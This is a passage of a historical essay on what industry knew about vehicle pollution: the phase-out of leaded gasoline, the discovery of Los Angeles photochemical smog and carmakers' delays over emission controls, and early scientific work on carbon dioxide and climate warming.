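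The price of alcohol was less of an obstacle than it had been in 1906. Enough lead to treat a gallon of gasoline cost about a cent. Blending in 10 percent alcohol would have added no more than that if alcohol cost at most ten cents a gallon more than gasoline, ignoring its lower energy content. The Ford Motor Company told a committee member in 1925 that manufacturers could make alcohol for 10 to 20 cents a gallon. A government report that year noted that about two dozen other industrial countries already used alcohol in motor fuel.

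Historians disagree about whether alcohol could have replaced lead. Rosner and Markowitz credit tetraethyl lead with making the powerful modern car possible. Stuart Leslie, a biographer of Kettering, wrote that Kettering's team had dismissed alcohol as a "will o' the wisp". Kovarik argues from General Motors papers released in 1991 that Kettering took alcohol much more seriously. Geologists then expected American oil to run short within a few decades, and Kettering hoped that leaded gasoline would bring in high-compression engines, which could later switch to alcohol. But he lost a power struggle with the General Motors and Standard Oil directors of the Ethyl corporation, and the companies dropped his plan when oil turned out to be plentiful and lead profitable.

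The evidence suggests that a combination of alcohol, benzene and better refining could have replaced much of the lead in gasoline in 1925, although alcohol alone could not have replaced it everywhere. The evidence does not support Midgley's statement that there was no alternative. Lead was attractive because a very small amount worked in any gasoline, and because the companies that sold it controlled the supply, whereas farmers and many other firms could make alcohol.

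Hamilton was right that there were better additives than lead, though she did not know the details. In an unpublished memoir, Kettering's colleague T. A. Boyd recalled that she called Kettering a murderer in the hallway during the conference and told him there were thousands of better things to put in gasoline. Kettering offered her twice her salary if she could name one.

### The end of leaded gasoline

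By the 1930s almost all American gasoline contained lead. Its removal began with limits on other pollutants. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide, unburned hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides by 90 percent. General Motors, which had sold its share of the Ethyl business in 1962, chose to meet the limits with catalytic converters. Lead ruins the platinum inside them, so new cars from the mid-1970s needed unleaded fuel.

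The Environmental Protection Agency also ordered refiners to reduce the lead in the rest of their gasoline. The Ethyl Corporation sued and won at first, but in 1976 the full appeals court reversed the decision, holding that the agency did not need proof of actual harm before acting. The ruling was close to what Henderson had asked for in 1925, but the judges did not know that. They wrote that people had begun to appreciate such dangers "only recently", and none of the lawyers had heard of the debate of the 1920s. When Chicago banned leaded gasoline in 1984, the *New York Times* called it the first ban of its kind, although the paper had reported New York's own ban sixty years earlier. The debate and the ban had been forgotten, which helps explain why people still describe the danger of lead as a late discovery.

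American refiners used about 200,000 tons of lead in 1973, four times Aub's forecast. By January 1986 the limit on lead in gasoline was a tenth of a gram per gallon, and in 1996 a ban on leaded gasoline for road vehicles took effect. Over the same two decades, the average amount of lead in young American children's blood fell from 16.5 to 3.6 micrograms per decilitre. Lead in paint and food cans was also becoming less common, so the change in gasoline does not account for the whole drop, but other countries saw similar declines when they gave up leaded fuel.

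According to the LEAD Group (2011), an Australian campaign organisation, Japan was the first country to finish phasing out leaded gasoline, in 1986. The European Union banned most leaded gasoline in 2000, and 25 African countries agreed in 2001 on a plan to remove it. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021.

Type Investigations' *The Secret History of Lead* (2000) cites a 1985 government study which estimated that lead-related heart disease killed up to 5,000 Americans a year before the phase-out. In 2022 the sociologist Michael McFarland and two colleagues combined blood tests with records of leaded gasoline use to estimate that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points each, or about 824 million points in total. The loss was greatest, at up to six points, among people born in the mid-to-late 1960s, when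 Kehoe was telling the Senate that leaded gasoline was not a public health problem.

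## What did carmakers know about smog, and when?

A group of Los Angeles doctors wrote to Kehoe's laboratory about lead in November 1953, just after the city had five days of exceptionally thick smog. The *Final Report* (1961) of the Air Pollution Foundation, a research body that local businessmen set up that month, says office workers reportedly walked off the job "in droves". The vice-mayor of Pasadena said his city might sue every oil refinery in Southern California. He did not threaten to sue carmakers, although chemists in Pasadena had already made smog from gasoline vapour.

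People complained about smelly exhaust in the 1890s and about carbon monoxide in the 1920s, but nobody could have learned about this kind of smog from those complaints. Nobody understood it until about 1950, so Benz and Ford could not have foreseen how it would form. Companies selling cars in the 1950s had much less excuse for not knowing.

### Smog without smoke

In the early 1940s, many people in Los Angeles began to complain of stinging eyes. Investigators traced most of the complaints to a wartime factory that made butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, but people's eyes still stung after the factory was gone. In 1947 the county set up an Air Pollution Control District, which made refineries, foundries and steel mills cut their smoke, dust and sulphur dioxide. By 1954 these emissions were below their 1940 level, but the smog was worse.

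The local weather was partly responsible for the smog. Air normally gets cooler with height, so warm, dirty air from the streets can rise and disperse. Los Angeles often has an inversion, a layer of warm air above the cooler air near the ground, which traps the pollution.

A football game in 1949 suggested that cars were causing smog. The Pop History Dig, a popular history website, describes how thousands of fans drove to a stadium in Berkeley, hundreds of miles north of Los Angeles, and sat through the game with burning eyes. A state legislative committee later found nothing unusual about that day except the traffic jam. It concluded that exhaust was responsible, but had little science to explain how.

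### Spinach, gasoline and rubber

Arie Haagen-Smit, a biochemist at the California Institute of Technology in Pasadena, began studying smog through the damage it did to crops. Plants were useful detectors because different poisons mark them in different ways. He and his colleagues used five plants and found that smog left a metallic sheen on the underside of spinach, beet and endive leaves, turned oats yellow and bleached alfalfa. Sulphur dioxide, a common industrial pollutant, did not leave these marks.

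The researchers put the plants in a closed room, filled it with a suspected mixture of gases and looked at the leaves. Ozone mixed with gasoline vapour produced damage they could not distinguish from smog damage. They used cracked gasoline, which refiners make by breaking up the large molecules in heavy oil. It contains many olefins, reactive hydrocarbons with a double bond. When the researchers distilled the gasoline and tested each portion, the portions that boiled between 39 and 69°C did the most harm.

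Next they replaced the ozone with nitrogen dioxide, one of the nitrogen oxides in exhaust, and used a Plexiglas room that let in sunlight. The plants showed the same damage, and the room smelled of smog and made people's eyes sting. People sensitive to smog compared the effect with what they felt on a bad day outdoors, so the researchers could test which parts of the gasoline irritated the eyes most.

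The team also measured ozone by how fast it cracked stretched rubber. A standard strip took 40 to 60 minutes to start cracking on a clear day and six minutes in severe smog. At night it hardly cracked, which suggested that sunlight helped make the ozone.

### How exhaust makes ozone

In the chemistry that scientists now accept, sunlight first splits nitrogen dioxide, and the loose oxygen atom joins an ordinary oxygen molecule to make ozone:

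NO₂ + sunlight → NO + O

O + O₂ → O₃

Left alone, the nitric oxide (NO) would soon destroy the ozone and turn back into nitrogen dioxide:

NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂

Hydrocarbons upset this balance. In polluted air they form peroxy radicals, short-lived molecules written RO₂, where R is what remains of the hydrocarbon. These convert nitric oxide back into nitrogen dioxide without using up any ozone:

NO + RO₂ → NO₂ + RO

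Sunlight can then split the nitrogen dioxide again, so a small amount of it can make a lot of ozone. Haagen-Smit identified the right ingredients and proposed a chain reaction of this sort, but he was wrong about a detail of the mechanism. He thought the radicals passed their oxygen directly to ordinary oxygen molecules.

In *The Control of Air Pollution in Los Angeles* (December 1954), Haagen-Smit argued against several other explanations for the ozone in smog. Severe smog contained about 0.5 parts per million of ozone, twenty times as much as country air, and he estimated that several thousand tons formed in a single smoggy day. Factories and electrical discharges could not make nearly that much, and the inversion would have kept out ozone from the upper atmosphere.

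Haagen-Smit also tested exhaust directly. A car cruising at a steady speed emitted about 600 parts per million each of hydrocarbons and nitrogen dioxide. Ozone did not form in such a concentrated mixture, but it did after air had diluted the exhaust about 600 times, to roughly one part per million of each, similar to the amounts in real smog. Dilution makes carbon monoxide less dangerous, but it allowed exhaust to form ozone.

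The amount of hydrocarbons depended heavily on how people drove. Haagen-Smit combined the county's exhaust tests with a survey of Los Angeles traffic:

| Driving | Share of time | Share of hydrocarbons |
|---|---|---|
| Idling | 18% | 17% |
| Accelerating | 18% | 8% |
| Cruising | 46% | 13% |
| Slowing down | 18% | 62% |

Cars in the area used about 12,000 tons of gasoline a day, and 7 to 10 percent of it, or about 1,000 tons, escaped through the exhaust. The oil industry was by then releasing about 250 tons a day. A few years earlier, the county had estimated that the two sources released nearly equal amounts, so the case against cars became much stronger as the refineries cut their emissions.

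The measurements also showed how much cleaner the air had to be. In the range that mattered, ozone rose in proportion to the concentration of hydrocarbons multiplied by that of nitrogen dioxide, so if both rose by 20 percent, ozone rose by 44 percent. To stop people's eyes stinging, air with 2 parts per million of hydrocarbons needed half of them removed if it held 0.4 parts per million of nitrogen dioxide, and three quarters removed if it held 0.8. Either cut brings the product down to 0.4. Nobody then had a satisfactory way to control nitrogen oxides, so the cuts had to be in hydrocarbons.

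Haagen-Smit added that Detroit had recently announced that it could feasibly reduce hydrocarbon emissions by 30 to 50 percent.

### The carmakers' objections

According to The Pop History Dig, which is openly critical of the industry, carmakers conceded in 1954 that cars were the largest single source of hydrocarbons in Los Angeles and that exhaust could form ozone. They asked for more research on how exhaust was linked to the actual harm, and in 1955 they still held that nobody had proved exhaust caused the sore eyes and damaged crops.

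The carmakers had some grounds for caution, since a sealed room is much simpler than the air over a city. Haagen-Smit had estimated the necessary cuts from tests with a single hydrocarbon, while exhaust contains many. He also could not tell whether smog was lighter on Sundays because of reduced traffic or idle factories. But the fumigation tests had already reproduced both the crop damage and the eye irritation. By 1955 the carmakers were asking for more certainty than they required for many of their other engineering decisions.

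After further proof in 1957, the industry returned to its earlier argument that smog was peculiar to Los Angeles. In February 1960 Karl Richards of the Automobile Manufacturers Association, the carmakers' trade body, told Congress that photochemical smog depended on the city's temperature inversions, mountains, light winds and strong sunlight. He thought it unlikely to occur as often or as severely anywhere else. The industry would not consider controls elsewhere in the country until someone showed that hydrocarbons were a problem there.

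Richards was right that Los Angeles had unusually bad conditions for smog, as Haagen-Smit had also pointed out. But that was no reason to keep selling cars without emission controls in Los Angeles, which had more cars per head than almost anywhere. It was also becoming a weak reason not to control emissions in the rest of the country, because people in New York and Philadelphia were reporting similar smog by the late 1950s. Carmakers were following the press coverage. Two months before Richards spoke, the Automobile Manufacturers Association sent its members newspaper clippings about smog and the harm it might do, in its *Information Bulletin on Automotive Aspects of Air Pollution* (1959).

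Smith Griswold, the county's air pollution chief, had tried to make the harm harder to ignore. In July 1956, according to Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute, he sat for two hours in a chamber while his staff pumped in ozone. He came out coughing, and told reporters that his Coca-Cola had tasted strange and that he had found it hard to concentrate. One man's experience is weak medical evidence, but it suggested that ozone harmed people as well as plants.

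### Kenneth Hahn's letters

Kenneth Hahn, one of the five elected supervisors who governed Los Angeles County, began writing to the carmakers before Haagen-Smit published his exhaust measurements. On 19 February 1953 Hahn (1953) told Henry Ford II that the county had about 2 million cars, twice as many as ten years earlier. He wrote that exhaust might not be the main cause of smog, but that it definitely appeared to contribute.

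Hahn asked whether Ford was doing any research to eliminate or substantially reduce exhaust vapours. He had five more specific questions:

1. Could a device on the exhaust pipe or manifold reduce the gases?
2. If so, could Ford mass-produce it cheaply?
3. If not, was anyone developing one?
4. What progress had there been towards burning fuel more completely?
5. Could anything added to gasoline make the exhaust harmless?

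Dan Chabek of Ford's News Department replied in March that Ford's engineers knew engines produced exhaust gases but felt that these "waste vapors are dissipated in the atmosphere quickly" and did not cause an air pollution problem. The company had therefore done no experiments aimed at "totally eliminating" them. Chabek added that modern engines did not smoke and that only old, badly maintained ones burned oil. He wrote that nobody had yet established the need for a device to reduce exhaust vapors, although Ford had done considerable research on more efficient combustion.

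Hahn had asked about both reducing and eliminating the gases, but Chabek addressed only eliminating them. His remarks about smoke resembled what magazines had written around 1910, but burning oil had little to do with photochemical smog, which could form from the exhaust of a new, well-maintained engine.

The reply is good evidence of what Ford was prepared to tell a county official, but weaker evidence of what its engineers believed, because it came from the press office and Chabek may not have asked the people who knew most. If the engineers did agree with it, they had either not read the Los Angeles research or not accepted it. Haagen-Smit's team had already made smog from gasoline vapour and nitrogen dioxide, but his figures on the dilution of exhaust did not appear until the following year.

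General Motors gave Hahn a more careful answer the same month, in a letter that The Pop History Dig quotes. The company accepted that studies in Los Angeles had indicated that exhaust might contribute to smog. But it said other cities did not seem to have the same trouble, and suggested that something peculiar to Los Angeles might also be involved. So in March 1953 at least one large carmaker knew that its cars were suspected of contributing to smog.

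Chrysler's position is clearer from its later work. It wanted to reduce emissions by modifying the engine rather than adding a device to the exhaust, and it kept to this view even while the companies were supposed to be cooperating. The preference made engineering sense, because a modified engine could burn hydrocarbons that a device would otherwise have to catch. But Hahn counted Chrysler among the companies that had refused his requests.

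He kept writing to all of them. In 1955 a carmaker told him that the industry would soon be able to recommend ways to reduce hydrocarbons. Nearly two years later he learned that its goal was to produce "deceleration devices" for the 1958 model year. These would cut the burst of unburned fuel when a car slowed down. In October 1960 the president of General Motors was "gratified to report" that the company's 1961 cars for California would have positive crankcase ventilation.

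Some gas leaks past the pistons into the crankcase, the housing below the cylinders. Carmakers had usually let it escape under the car, but this simple device sent it back to the cylinders to burn. The Pop History Dig says that the industry had known the technique since the 1930s and that it dealt with only about a quarter of a car's hydrocarbons. Hahn wrote back that he was disappointed.

In April 1965, Hahn (1965) told President Lyndon Johnson he had learned from twelve years of letters that the companies would not reduce pollution voluntarily, and he asked for a law. James Quigley, an assistant secretary at the federal health department, replied that there was "unequivocal evidence" of the need to reduce car pollution throughout the country. He also thought it could be done, because the carmakers had announced how they would comply with California's new exhaust rules, but he wanted national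 tests first. California required exhaust controls on new cars from the 1966 model year, twelve years after the industry had said that a substantial reduction was feasible.

### The Air Pollution Foundation

The carmakers also learned about smog through the Air Pollution Foundation, which they helped to fund. More than 75 businessmen, officials and churchmen agreed to found it on 2 November 1953, during the smog siege. It was to pay for research, publish its findings and close when it had the answers. The trustees promised to look for facts "without fear or favor", and the staff later wrote that no contributor had ever asked them to soften a conclusion.

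The Foundation took even unlikely ideas seriously. In *Los Angeles Smog Problem* (1954), Bernard Vonnegut, an atmospheric scientist at the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, proposed studying whether black smoke could disperse the smog. The smoke would absorb sunlight and warm the air around it, which might then rise through the inversion. He considered this partly because he thought cars and incinerators were probably an important source of smog, and policing so many of them would be difficult.

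On 29 June 1954 the Air Pollution Foundation elected Charles Kettering to its board. Kettering, whose laboratory had developed leaded gasoline, was then a director and research consultant of General Motors, and the Automobile Manufacturers Association had nominated him. In a press release that survives with Vonnegut's proposal, the Foundation's president, Lauren Hitchcock, called the choice an encouraging sign that the industry was "plunging into the serious task" of reducing pollution from cars. Kettering was still a trustee in 1956, when the Foundation's letterhead also listed James Zeder, a senior engineer at Chrysler (Air Pollution Foundation, 1956).

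These two trustees were unusually well placed to understand what their staff wrote, though they may not have read all of it. *First Technical Progress Report* (Hitchcock, Neiburger and colleagues, 1955), published in March 1955, covered the composition of exhaust, its potential to form smog and the devices that might control it. Charles Heinen, also of Chrysler, sat on the Foundation's technical advisory committee. By the mid-1950s the research was reaching people who could have explained it to the managements of two of the largest carmakers.

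The carmakers' association gave the Air Pollution Foundation money for seven years, as did the Ethyl Corporation and DuPont, which made the lead additive used in gasoline. Oil companies had representatives among its trustees and advisers, and the Foundation recorded that critics at a county budget hearing called it "an oil company-supported institution". Its staff eventually concluded that exhaust was the only remaining cause of Los Angeles smog.

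The carmakers' funding evidently did not sway that conclusion, which was unwelcome to them. It suited the oil companies better, which people in Los Angeles had been blaming for years. The Air Pollution Foundation also opposed a county rule against burning fuel oil in summer, and warned in 1961 that further controls on factories and refineries would do needless economic damage. Its finding about exhaust is still credible, because Haagen-Smit and the county had reached much the same conclusion from their own measurements.

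The staff expected Los Angeles to be "smog-free" by the summer of 1968 if everything went to plan. In January 1967 *Time* magazine reported that the smog had grown worse.

### The suit of January 1969

In a speech in June 1964, Griswold blamed the slow progress on the carmakers' 1953 agreement to pool their research on smog. He thought it had mainly guaranteed that no company would "break ranks" and start competing to build a cleaner car. Ralph Nader, a young lawyer starting out as a consumer advocate, pointed out to him that the agreement might break the antitrust laws, which forbid companies to agree not to compete. In January 1965 the county supervisors asked the US Attorney General to investigate.

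A federal grand jury in Los Angeles heard witnesses and reviewed company documents for eighteen months, but the government dismissed it without an indictment. On 10 January 1969, in the last days of the Johnson administration, the Justice Department instead filed a civil suit accusing General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association of conspiring since 1953 to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls. The suit also accused them of agreeing not to compete for other people's patents on such equipment.

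Fifteen states later sued over the same alleged conspiracy, and the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970) gives the details. The states alleged that the companies had agreed to install equipment only on a common date and to limit publicity about their research. They also alleged two particular delays:

- In 1961 the companies agreed to hold back positive crankcase ventilation outside California until the 1963 models, though they could have fitted it to the 1962 models and some of them were willing to do so.
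- In late 1962 and 1963 they agreed to delay an improved version that California was planning to require.

If the states were right about the one-year delay, it could have added roughly 800 tons of avoidable hydrocarbons a day to the air. This rough estimate starts from Haagen-Smit's figures, which work out at about 0.8 pounds of hydrocarbons a day from the exhaust of an average Los Angeles car. If a quarter of a car's hydrocarbons came from the crankcase and the rest from the exhaust, ignoring evaporation, the crankcase gave off about 0.27 pounds a day. American factories built nearly 7 million cars in 1962, perhaps 6 million of them for sale outside California. Those 6 million cars would together have released the 800 tons a day for as long as they stayed on the road without the device.

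The clearest public evidence was the companies' patent agreement of 1 July 1955. Judge Manuel Real, who handled the later suits, summarised it in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973). The companies licensed their pollution control patents to one another and exchanged technical data. No company could publish its development work or announce a finished device unless the others agreed. Real noted that the licensing agreement was not illegal in itself, and such sharing can sometimes speed up research. But a carmaker could expect little advantage from inventing a better device, and did not have to fear falling behind if it invented nothing.

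### Research or delay?

The companies said they had been cooperating to solve a hard problem. They told Real it was impossible to imagine how many frustrations and failures each would have met alone. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*, a January 1969 report on the suit, says the federal government had itself encouraged carmakers to collaborate on pollution controls.

After eight months of negotiation, the two sides settled through a consent decree, a court order whose terms both parties accept in advance. The court entered it on 29 October 1969, and the text appears in the State of Washington's *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970). The decree barred the companies from conspiring to delay pollution controls or agreeing on when to install them. They also had to leave the 1955 agreement, license the patents it covered to anyone free of charge, and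 open their recent technical reports to outsiders who agreed to share any resulting patents on reasonable terms.

The judge approved this order without hearing testimony or making any finding of fact, and the companies admitted nothing. They had refused to settle on any other terms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's opinion in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n*, which the Supreme Court affirmed in March 1970. Cities and states wanted an admission because they could have used it in their own claims for triple damages.

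The decree is therefore poor evidence either way about what the companies had intended. Even an innocent company had reason to settle, since a trial could have brought years of expense and bad publicity. General Motors' lawyer said in 1970 that the company had settled to free its experts to work on pollution, and Chrysler's lawyer called the remaining claims "utterly without merit". The government also had reasons to settle. Attorney General John Mitchell said that a trial might have taken ten years.

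Critics thought the government had given up a strong case. The grand jury foreman told the *Los Angeles Times* there was "a great deal more" to it than the decree suggested, and he believed the jurors would have indicted if the Justice Department had asked them to. In May 1971 Representative Phillip Burton released a confidential Justice Department memo recommending criminal prosecution, according to an index of documents on the Care for Crash Victims website. In *Smelly Business*, Nader complained that the companies had escaped without a fine, an admission or any duty to do more research.

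The foreman and the government's lawyers had seen evidence that the public had not, so their opinions carry some weight. But they had heard mainly the prosecution's side, and no defence lawyer had cross-examined the witnesses. The court left the grand jury's evidence with the Justice Department, where people suing the companies could ask for it if they showed good cause. The Pop History Dig's claim that the settlement would seal the evidence forever is therefore too strong.

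The states' suits did not settle the matter either. The states first asked the Supreme Court to hear their case directly. General Motors' *Supplemental Memorandum in Opposition to Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1971) argued that Congress had already dealt with the problem through the Clean Air Amendments of 1970. The Court sent the states to the lower courts, where Judge Real heard their claims. They wanted him to make the companies fit pollution controls to cars already sold.

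Real criticized the companies but dismissed the claims. He wrote that they had responded "somewhat reluctantly" once researchers traced smog to the car in the early 1950s, that their conduct had at times come close to sleight of hand, and that the results of their cooperation were "less than spectacular". He assumed for the sake of argument that they had made some agreement to delay controls, but reasoned that antitrust law exists to protect competition and that the states were really asking him to stop a nuisance. By then the states had conceded that their case did not depend on proving any specific delay, so no court ever decided whether the alleged delays of 1961 to 1963 took place.

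The lawsuits leave less doubt about what the carmakers knew. The companies argued in their defence that they had been working together on smog since the 1950s, which they could hardly have done without knowing that people suspected cars of causing it. In 1954 they also conceded that cars were the largest source of one ingredient of smog in Los Angeles, so from then on they were selling cars with that knowledge, whatever they privately thought about the remaining uncertainties.

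Even if carmakers deliberately held back pollution controls, competition might not have produced them sooner. As in 1900, buyers had little reason to pay for cleaner exhaust, so a company might have left a device off its cars without any agreement with its rivals. Real remarked that carmakers had always competed freely in selling cars, and that smog was, if anything, "the consequence of the free marketing of a smog producing product".

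## Could anyone have foreseen that cars would help to warm the climate?

Carbon dioxide from cars is a concern mainly because it warms the Earth, and drivers could not have discovered that from headaches or sore eyes. The gas is invisible and odorless, and breathing it at the levels found in a street is harmless. The catalytic converters that carmakers fitted in the 1970s to meet the smog rules slightly increase carbon dioxide emissions, because they turn carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons into carbon dioxide and water.

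Suleyman's remark that the engine's creators gave no thought to the ice caps is therefore much easier to believe than the claim that nobody foresaw dirty air. To foresee the warming, someone had to know that carbon dioxide traps heat and that burning fuel adds it to the air faster than oceans, plants and rocks remove it. They also had to expect enough cars to make a difference. People learned these things at very different times.

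### Before Benz

In 1824 the French mathematician Joseph Fourier argued that sunlight gets into the atmosphere more easily than heat from the ground gets out, which keeps the Earth warm. In 1856 the American scientist Eunice Foote put glass cylinders of different gases in the sun and found that carbon dioxide heated up the most. She remarked that an atmosphere of that gas would make the Earth hot. The Spinoff's *The New Zealand news nugget circling the globe 110 years after publication* (2022) overstates her finding by crediting her with identifying the atmosphere's main heat-trapping gas. Water vapour traps more heat than carbon dioxide, and Foote measured how the gases warmed in sunlight, not how well they absorbed heat from the ground.

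John Tyndall, a physicist in London, measured that kind of absorption a few years later by sending heat through tubes of gas. In an 1861 lecture, he said that every variation in water vapour "must produce a change of climate" and that similar remarks applied to carbon dioxide (quoted in Crawford, 1997, *Arrhenius' 1896 Model of the Greenhouse Effect in Context*). He thought such variations might explain every climate change geologists had found.

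A well-read engineer in 1886 could have combined this with Babbage's remark that steam engines were adding carbon dioxide to the air, and concluded that engines would warm the Earth, but there is no sign that any did. Such an engineer could not have said by how much, because nobody had calculated that, and Tyndall had been thinking of natural changes over geological time.

### Arrhenius and coal

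In 1896, ten years after Benz's patent, the Swedish chemist Arrhenius published the first calculation of how carbon dioxide in the air affects temperature, in *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air upon the Temperature*. He wanted to explain the ice ages. Crawford traces the work to debates at the Stockholm Physics Society, whose members were arguing about glaciers rather than industry.

Arrhenius needed to know how much heat the carbon dioxide and water vapour in the air absorb. No laboratory could measure this directly, so he used an American astronomer's records of the heat that reaches the Earth from the moon. The moon's rays pass through more air when the moon is low than when it is high, so he could estimate how much each gas absorbs by comparing the two. He then calculated, for each season and each band of latitude, the temperature at which the ground and air would lose as much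 heat as they gained. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, so he repeated the calculations with moister air. By one estimate, the work took between 10,000 and 100,000 calculations.

These are his results for the average change over a year, in degrees Celsius:

| Carbon dioxide compared with 1896 | Just north of the equator | 60 to 70 degrees north |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | −3.0 | −3.1 |
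| One and a half times | +3.2 | +3.5 |
| Double | +5.0 | +6.1 |
| Three times | +7.3 | +9.3 |

Arrhenius noticed that each *multiplication* of the carbon dioxide adds about the same number of degrees. In modern notation, if *S* is the warming from one doubling, the warming when carbon dioxide rises from C₀ to C is

ΔT = S × log₂(C ÷ C₀)

Scientists still use this rule, but they now put *S* at about 3°C, roughly half his figure. Crawford notes that the moon data covered only the smaller changes in Arrhenius's table, so he had to extrapolate to get his result for a doubling.

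The paper also includes a passage on coal by Arrhenius's colleague Arvid Högbom, a geologist. Högbom estimated that the world burned about 500 million tons of coal a year, which released about a thousandth as much carbon dioxide as the air already held. But he thought these emissions only balanced the carbon dioxide that rocks remove as they weather, and that industry's contribution was temporary. A reader could therefore have learned from the paper that carbon dioxide warms the Earth and that burning coal produces it, but had no reason to expect coal to warm the Earth.

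Arrhenius was bolder in a popular lecture that year. He calculated that the oceans would absorb five sixths of any carbon dioxide people added. According to Crawford, he expected the amount in the air to double in 3,000 years without oceans and in 500 years with them, and the temperature to rise by 3 to 4°C. Some of this must be a mistake, because oceans that absorb carbon dioxide would slow the rise. The numbers make sense if the two periods are swapped and he meant an increase of one half. If people added a thousandth of the amount in the air each year, that increase would take 500 years without oceans and 3,000 years with them. His table gives a warming of between 3 and 4°C for an increase of that size.

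He welcomed the change, telling his audience in Stockholm that it would let our descendants "live under a warmer sky and in a less harsh environment". By 1908 the world was burning far more coal, and he expected industry to alter the air noticeably within a few centuries. He hoped this would bring better harvests and help prevent another ice age.

The air now contains roughly 45 percent more carbon dioxide than in 1896. Arrhenius understood the kind of effect and much of its mechanism, but a change he expected to take about 3,000 years has nearly happened in 130. His main mistake was assuming that people would keep burning fuel at the rate of the 1890s.

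### In the newspapers

Arrhenius's idea soon reached newspaper readers, though in distorted form. *This Day in History* reproduces a notice headed "Hint to Coal Consumers" from an Alabama newspaper, the *Selma Morning Times*, of October 1902. The notice wrongly attributed to a Swedish professor a new theory of human extinction, in which coal smoke would heat the Earth almost to boiling point over tens of thousands of years.

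*Popular Mechanics* gave a more accurate account in "Remarkable Weather of 1911", published in March 1912. According to Air Mail's *Storm Clouds Brewing*, the article used weather records to check whether winters were getting milder, as many older men believed, and mentioned Arrhenius's theory. Zinn Education Project's *Article Links Coal Burning and Global Temperatures* calls it one of the first news items to connect coal, carbon dioxide and rising temperatures.

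A picture caption from the article circulated more widely than the article itself. British and Australian papers reprinted it, and on 14 August 1912 it appeared in the *Rodney & Otamatea Times*, a small New Zealand newspaper. According to the caption, the world's furnaces burned 2 billion tons of coal a year and added 7 billion tons of carbon dioxide to the air, which made the air "a more effective blanket for the earth", an effect that "may be considerable in a few centuries".

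The Model T had been on sale for four years by then, and a magazine about machinery must have had many readers who built or repaired cars. Anyone in the motor trade could have seen the article. But The Spinoff shows that the New Zealand editors treated the caption as a minor item, printing it among short pieces about nickel kitchen utensils and a machine for skipping. The caption also blamed furnaces and did not mention cars.

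### Carbon dioxide from the cars of 1910

Leaving cars out was reasonable at the time, as a rough calculation shows. The United States had almost 500,000 motor vehicles in 1910. Suppose that the whole world had 700,000, and that each travelled 5,000 kilometres a year on 15 litres of gasoline per 100 kilometres. Each would have burned 750 litres a year, and a litre of gasoline produces about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide. The total is

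700,000 × 750 × 2.3 kg ≈ 1.2 million tonnes

The caption's figure for the world was too high. Modern estimates put emissions from all fossil fuels in 1910 at about 3 billion tonnes. The figures for today are rounded.

| Source | Carbon dioxide a year, million tonnes | Share of world fossil fuel emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Cars in 1910 | 1.2 | 0.04% |
| All fossil fuels in 1910 | 3,000 | 100% |
| Cars and vans today | 3,500 | 9% |
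| All fossil fuels today | 38,000 | 100% |

Even if the assumptions about distance and fuel are wrong by a factor of three, cars produced only about a thousandth of the world's emissions in 1910. Today cars and vans emit more than the whole world did then.

About 7.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide would raise its concentration in the air by one part per million. At their 1910 rate of emissions, cars would have needed about 6,500 years to do that, even if all their carbon dioxide had stayed in the air. By Arrhenius's estimate of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, the Earth would have warmed by less than 0.03°C in that time.

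A car builder who did this calculation in 1910 would have concluded that his product did not matter. He would have had to multiply the result by several thousand to get a worrying answer. Salom had seemed far-sighted in 1896 for imagining thousands of gasoline cars in the streets, and there are now more than a billion in the world.

### Callendar and Plass

Most scientists thought Arrhenius was wrong. Carbon dioxide absorbs heat only at certain wavelengths, and in 1900 the Swedish physicist Knut Ångström argued that the gas already in the air absorbed nearly all it could at those wavelengths. If so, adding more would make little difference. Many meteorologists held this view for decades, so an expert would probably have told any car builder who asked that there was no need to worry.

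Guy Callendar, a British steam engineer, revived the theory in a 1938 paper for the Royal Meteorological Society. He compared temperature records from about 150 weather stations and found that the world had been warming by about 0.005°C a year. He estimated that burning fuel had produced 150 billion tons of carbon dioxide over the previous half-century and that about three quarters of it was still in the air. By his estimate, this carbon dioxide accounted for more than half of the warming. The meteorologists who discussed his paper were mostly unconvinced. Like Arrhenius, Callendar expected the warming to do good, by helping farmers in the north and holding back the glaciers.

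In the 1950s the physicist Gilbert Plass answered Ångström's objection. He had better measurements of how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and a computer to work through the atmosphere layer by layer. Heat escapes to space mainly from high, thin air. Adding carbon dioxide makes heat escape from higher up, where the air is colder and gives off less heat, so the Earth warms until it again loses as much heat as it absorbs from the sun. This happens even if the air near the ground already absorbs all the heat it can. In 1956 Plass calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 3.6°C.

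No car builder seems to have written before 1950 that exhaust would warm the climate, although such a statement may survive in papers nobody has searched. The lack of a known statement is weak evidence by itself that car builders did not foresee the warming, but scientists' writings also suggest that they did not. Arrhenius and Callendar knew more about the subject than almost anyone, and they wrote about coal or fuel in general and expected the warming to be beneficial. It would be surprising if Benz or Ford had seen a danger in car exhaust that both scientists had missed.

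### Smog money for Charles Keeling

Carmakers had less excuse from the mid-1950s, because of a study they helped pay for. In 1954 the Air Pollution Foundation wanted to know how much of Los Angeles's pollution came from petroleum and how much from burning rubbish. Samuel Epstein, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, proposed measuring carbon isotopes, which are forms of carbon with different weights. Coal and oil contain relatively little carbon-13 and almost no carbon-14, so burning them produces carbon dioxide with a different mix of isotopes than burning paper or wood does.

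In his proposal of 15 November 1954, included in Climate Files' *DeSmog Investigation*, Epstein explained that tree rings had contained a smaller share of carbon-13 since 1840, probably because people were burning coal and petroleum. He wrote that the effects of changing carbon dioxide levels on climate, plants and the oceans "may ultimately prove of considerable significance to civilization". The trustees approved the project the next day, with a budget of $13,814, and Epstein gave the work to a young researcher named Charles Keeling.

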